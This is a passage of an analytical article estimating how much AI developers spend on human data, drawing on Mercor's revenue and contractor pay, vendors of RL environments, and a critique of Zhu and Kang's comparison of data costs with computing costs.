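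None of these recipes comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. For those companies, the better evidence is what they pay.

### Mercor's revenue and payroll

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year's revenue, or $559 million, came from developers of foundation models (large models that can do many kinds of tasks). Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

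These figures cover everything customers paid. 周 (2026) reports in *揭秘Mercor* that Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. So about $370 million of the model developers' money went to contractors.

The investment research firm Sacra estimates in its profile *Mercor* that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June and $3 billion at the end of October. Foody announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

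In May 2026 Mercor said it was paying more than 30,000 active contractors over $14 million a week, or $2 million a day. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of what Mercor would have been earning at the time. Payments doubled in about three months while the number of contractors apparently changed little, so contractors were, on average, working longer or earning more per hour.

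Most of the contractors seem to work part time. Sacra cites an earlier average of more than $85 an hour. At that rate, May's payments covered at most 165,000 hours a week, or about five and a half hours per contractor. Some contractors earned much less than the average. In November 2025, a project involving Meta's short videos, whose chat group had once had over 5,000 members, suddenly ended. Some contractors who had earned $21 an hour on it were invited to another project at $16. Mercor disputed the press reports, and Foody later said that contractors had known the work was temporary.

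Mercor expects to pay contractors a smaller share of its revenue. In projections for investors, its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay) rises from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. At most 44 cents of each dollar would then go to contractors, compared with 67 cents now. Some of the rest already pays for computing. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Spending on "human data" can therefore grow while the share that pays for human work falls.

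The same projections put Mercor's 2030 revenue at nearly $69 billion, with less than a third from model developers. Companies seeking investment have an incentive to forecast high revenue, but even in this forecast most of the growth comes from other businesses.

### What the contractors make

In *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, Palazzolo described Mercor's contractors as rating AI answers or teaching the model a better approach. Rating answers is human feedback in the narrow sense. Mercor's annualised revenue had just reached $100 million at the time.

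The work 周 describes in 2026 is mostly writing. On some projects a "writer" creates a prompt, any accompanying files and the grading criteria, and a "reviewer" approves the task or sends it back. The reviewer is therefore judging another person's work rather than a model's. One advertisement offered bilingual Chinese lawyers $70 to $80 an hour, for at least 20 hours a week over two months, to translate, rewrite and organise legal material and check its terminology.

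Software tasks can take more preparation. To make one fault-finding task for APEX-SWE, a test that Mercor built with Cognition, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also sets up chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair. The same program or rubric can then be used to check whether a model has fixed the fault on any number of attempts.

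Experts sometimes still grade the answers themselves, but Mercor can also have an AI system apply the experts' criteria. Mercor told TIME that AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on its APEX tests. Where Mercor considers that close enough, it can have people write the criteria and leave most of the grading to a model.

These examples come from projects that Mercor or its contractors have made public. The company sometimes hides the customer's name even from the people doing the work, so nobody can tell how typical these examples are.

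### Other vendors and the market for environments

Surge AI and Scale AI, like Mercor, are large suppliers. Surge had annual revenue of more than $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which cited Reuters. Scale earned about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, by Palazzolo and Weinberg, still described the industry's work as "laboriously grading the quality" of AI companies' model outputs.

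Barber and Denain report that Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell RL environments too. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Higher revenue at one of these vendors may therefore come from selling more human-labelled data, more RL environments, or both.

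Vendors' revenue also excludes the work that AI companies do themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing" of environments. Companies that build their own avoid paying a vendor's margin and keep their training priorities secret.

Environment contracts are often worth between $100,000 and several million dollars a quarter. A convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, about 15 times as much as a simple copy of a website. In 2025, Anthropic discussed spending $1 billion on environments, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks at the usual $200 to $2,000 each. Its actual spending may have been quite different.

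One employee of a company that sells environments for AI models estimated that customers wanted 10 to 20 times as many for reinforcement learning as for benchmarks. Developers that trail the leaders more often use the environments to collect good solutions and train a model to imitate them, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Neither kind of training normally requires a person to judge the model's attempts.

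The market may also be spreading geographically. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Why one estimate puts human data above computing

Zhu and Kang's estimate that human data costs more than computing seems to conflict with training budgets in the tens of billions, mainly because of what they counted.

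Zhu and Kang calculated the cost of data in 2024 by adding up the estimated revenue of the large labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They calculated the cost of computing by adding up the final training runs of six models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2. By this method, data cost 3.1 times as much as computing.

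The first total includes nearly everything the vendors sold. Some of it went into experiments, tests and unreleased models, and some went to customers that don't build language models. The second total leaves out experiments, failed runs and models that weren't on the list. In its analysis of OpenAI's computing, Epoch AI also counts the final run separately from the trial runs that prepare for it. A fair comparison would treat experiments the same way in both totals.

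Zhu and Kang don't give their totals in dollars, but the vendors' reported revenues allow a rough estimate. Scale's $870 million, Surge's $1 billion and Mercor's $35 million at most add up to about $1.9 billion, assuming that Surge's figure, reported in mid-2025, also fits 2024. If Zhu and Kang's total was similar, the six final runs cost about $0.6 billion.

OpenAI alone spent much more than that. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, it spent $3 billion on computing for training in 2024 and another $1 billion, spread over several years, on computing for research. Its entire research and development budget, which also covers staff, was $7.81 billion, according to leaked documents described by TechSpot.

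The vendors' combined revenue might be about $4.9 billion in 2026. This estimate adds $1.9 billion for Mercor, based on its first-half revenue and its growth since then, to the latest figures for Surge and Scale, which are more than a year old. OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

| What the vendors' total revenue is compared with | Spending | Revenue as a share of that spending |
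|---|---|---|
| Final runs of six models, 2024 | about $0.6 billion | 310% |
| OpenAI's computing for training, 2024 | $3 billion | 63% |
| OpenAI's computing for training and research, 2024 | $4 billion | 48% |
| OpenAI's whole research and development budget, 2024 | $7.8 billion | 24% |
| OpenAI's planned spending on training, 2026 | $32 billion | 15% |

Every row but the first still overstates the cost of human data, because it compares what all customers paid with what one company spent. If OpenAI accounted for a quarter of the vendors' revenue in 2026, it would pay them about $1.2 billion, or 4% of its training budget. The actual fraction is unknown, but human data would cost OpenAI more than training only if it bought several times as much as all these vendors appear to sell.

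Human input in the broad sense appears to have become a smaller share of spending between 2024 and 2026. If vendors' revenue had grown as fast as OpenAI's training budget, it would have reached about $20 billion in 2026. Even if Surge and Scale had each tripled their revenue, the total would be only about $11 billion. However, OpenAI may have expanded faster than its competitors, and reporters may not have counted exactly the same costs as "training" in both years.

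Zhu and Kang expected the opposite because they calculated that data costs had grown 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs had grown only 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure can't be right for the whole market. If the vendors earned $1.9 billion in 2024, it would mean that together they earned only about $22 million in 2023. Meta alone used 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, released in 2023. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that most of the growth came from Mercor, a tiny company at the time, and that such rates won't last.

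They also examined two models individually, which avoids comparing the cost of all data with the cost of final training runs alone. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training examples. At an assumed price of $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which learned to write database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would have cost $60,000 at the same price.

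The result depends on the assumed price. For MiniMax-M1, data cost more than computing only if the average example cost more than $3.57. Zhu and Kang say their price applies to examples labelled by a person, not to those that came from another model. Using existing exam questions, as DeepSeek did for R1, costs far less than paying an expert to write each one. The case studies do resemble Mercor's run on GLM 4.7, a small training run in which experts could easily cost more than the chips.

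### What OpenAI expected to pay for data

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an older OpenAI forecast, in which the company expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article doesn't make clear which year that was. PC Gamer suggested that OpenAI might be planning to train more on text written by AI.

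Forecasts for computing, by contrast, have risen. OpenAI raised its forecast for training spending in 2026 from $19 billion to $32 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. It now expects to spend about $65 billion on training in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. With the cost of running its models included, the total is $665 billion, Muppidi and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. If data does cost $200 million a year, it would be 0.3% of the 2027 training budget.

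The Decoder's account of the newer forecast gives no separate figure for data, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still expects the cost of data to fall. Mercor's growth makes that doubtful. If OpenAI accounted for a quarter of what model developers were paying Mercor in June, it was spending about $455 million a year with that one vendor. But OpenAI's original figure may also have included licences for books and news articles, and OpenAI may record spending on environments under another heading.

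Data spending could grow a lot and still be a small share of training spending. Suppose Mercor meets its 2030 forecast of $69 billion and model developers provide a third of that, or $23 billion. If OpenAI's $440 billion covers 2026 to 2030, the company will spend an average of about $114 billion a year on training from 2028 to 2030. All model developers' payments to Mercor would then equal about a fifth of OpenAI's annual training budget alone.

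Anthropic's computing commitments are on a similar scale. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, puts them at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic spread that evenly over ten years, $1 billion a year for environments would equal a little over 1% of the annual amount, though the commitments probably also cover computing for customers.

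### How much of the money buys judgements

Zhu and Kang's estimate, the leaked budgets and Mercor's reported revenue don't separate payments for judging a model's answers from payments for writing tasks and graders. An expert may write a task, read a model's attempts at it and correct the rubric on the same day, and the customer receives one bill for all of it.

If all the vendors pay workers two-thirds of their revenue, as Mercor does, workers will receive about $3.3 billion of the estimated $4.9 billion in 2026. Human feedback in the narrow sense, meaning judgements that go directly into training, would cost about $330 million if it accounts for a tenth of that pay, and about $1.6 billion if it accounts for half. Those amounts equal 1% and 5% of OpenAI's planned training budget, and a smaller percentage of what all developers spend.

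These totals omit smaller vendors, annotators whom AI companies employ directly, and reactions from users, who aren't paid. They also don't show human feedback's share of post-training alone, because the published budgets don't separate post-training from pretraining. A buyer could answer the main question fairly easily by counting the hours contractors spend judging models' answers separately from the hours they spend writing the material that machines use to judge them.
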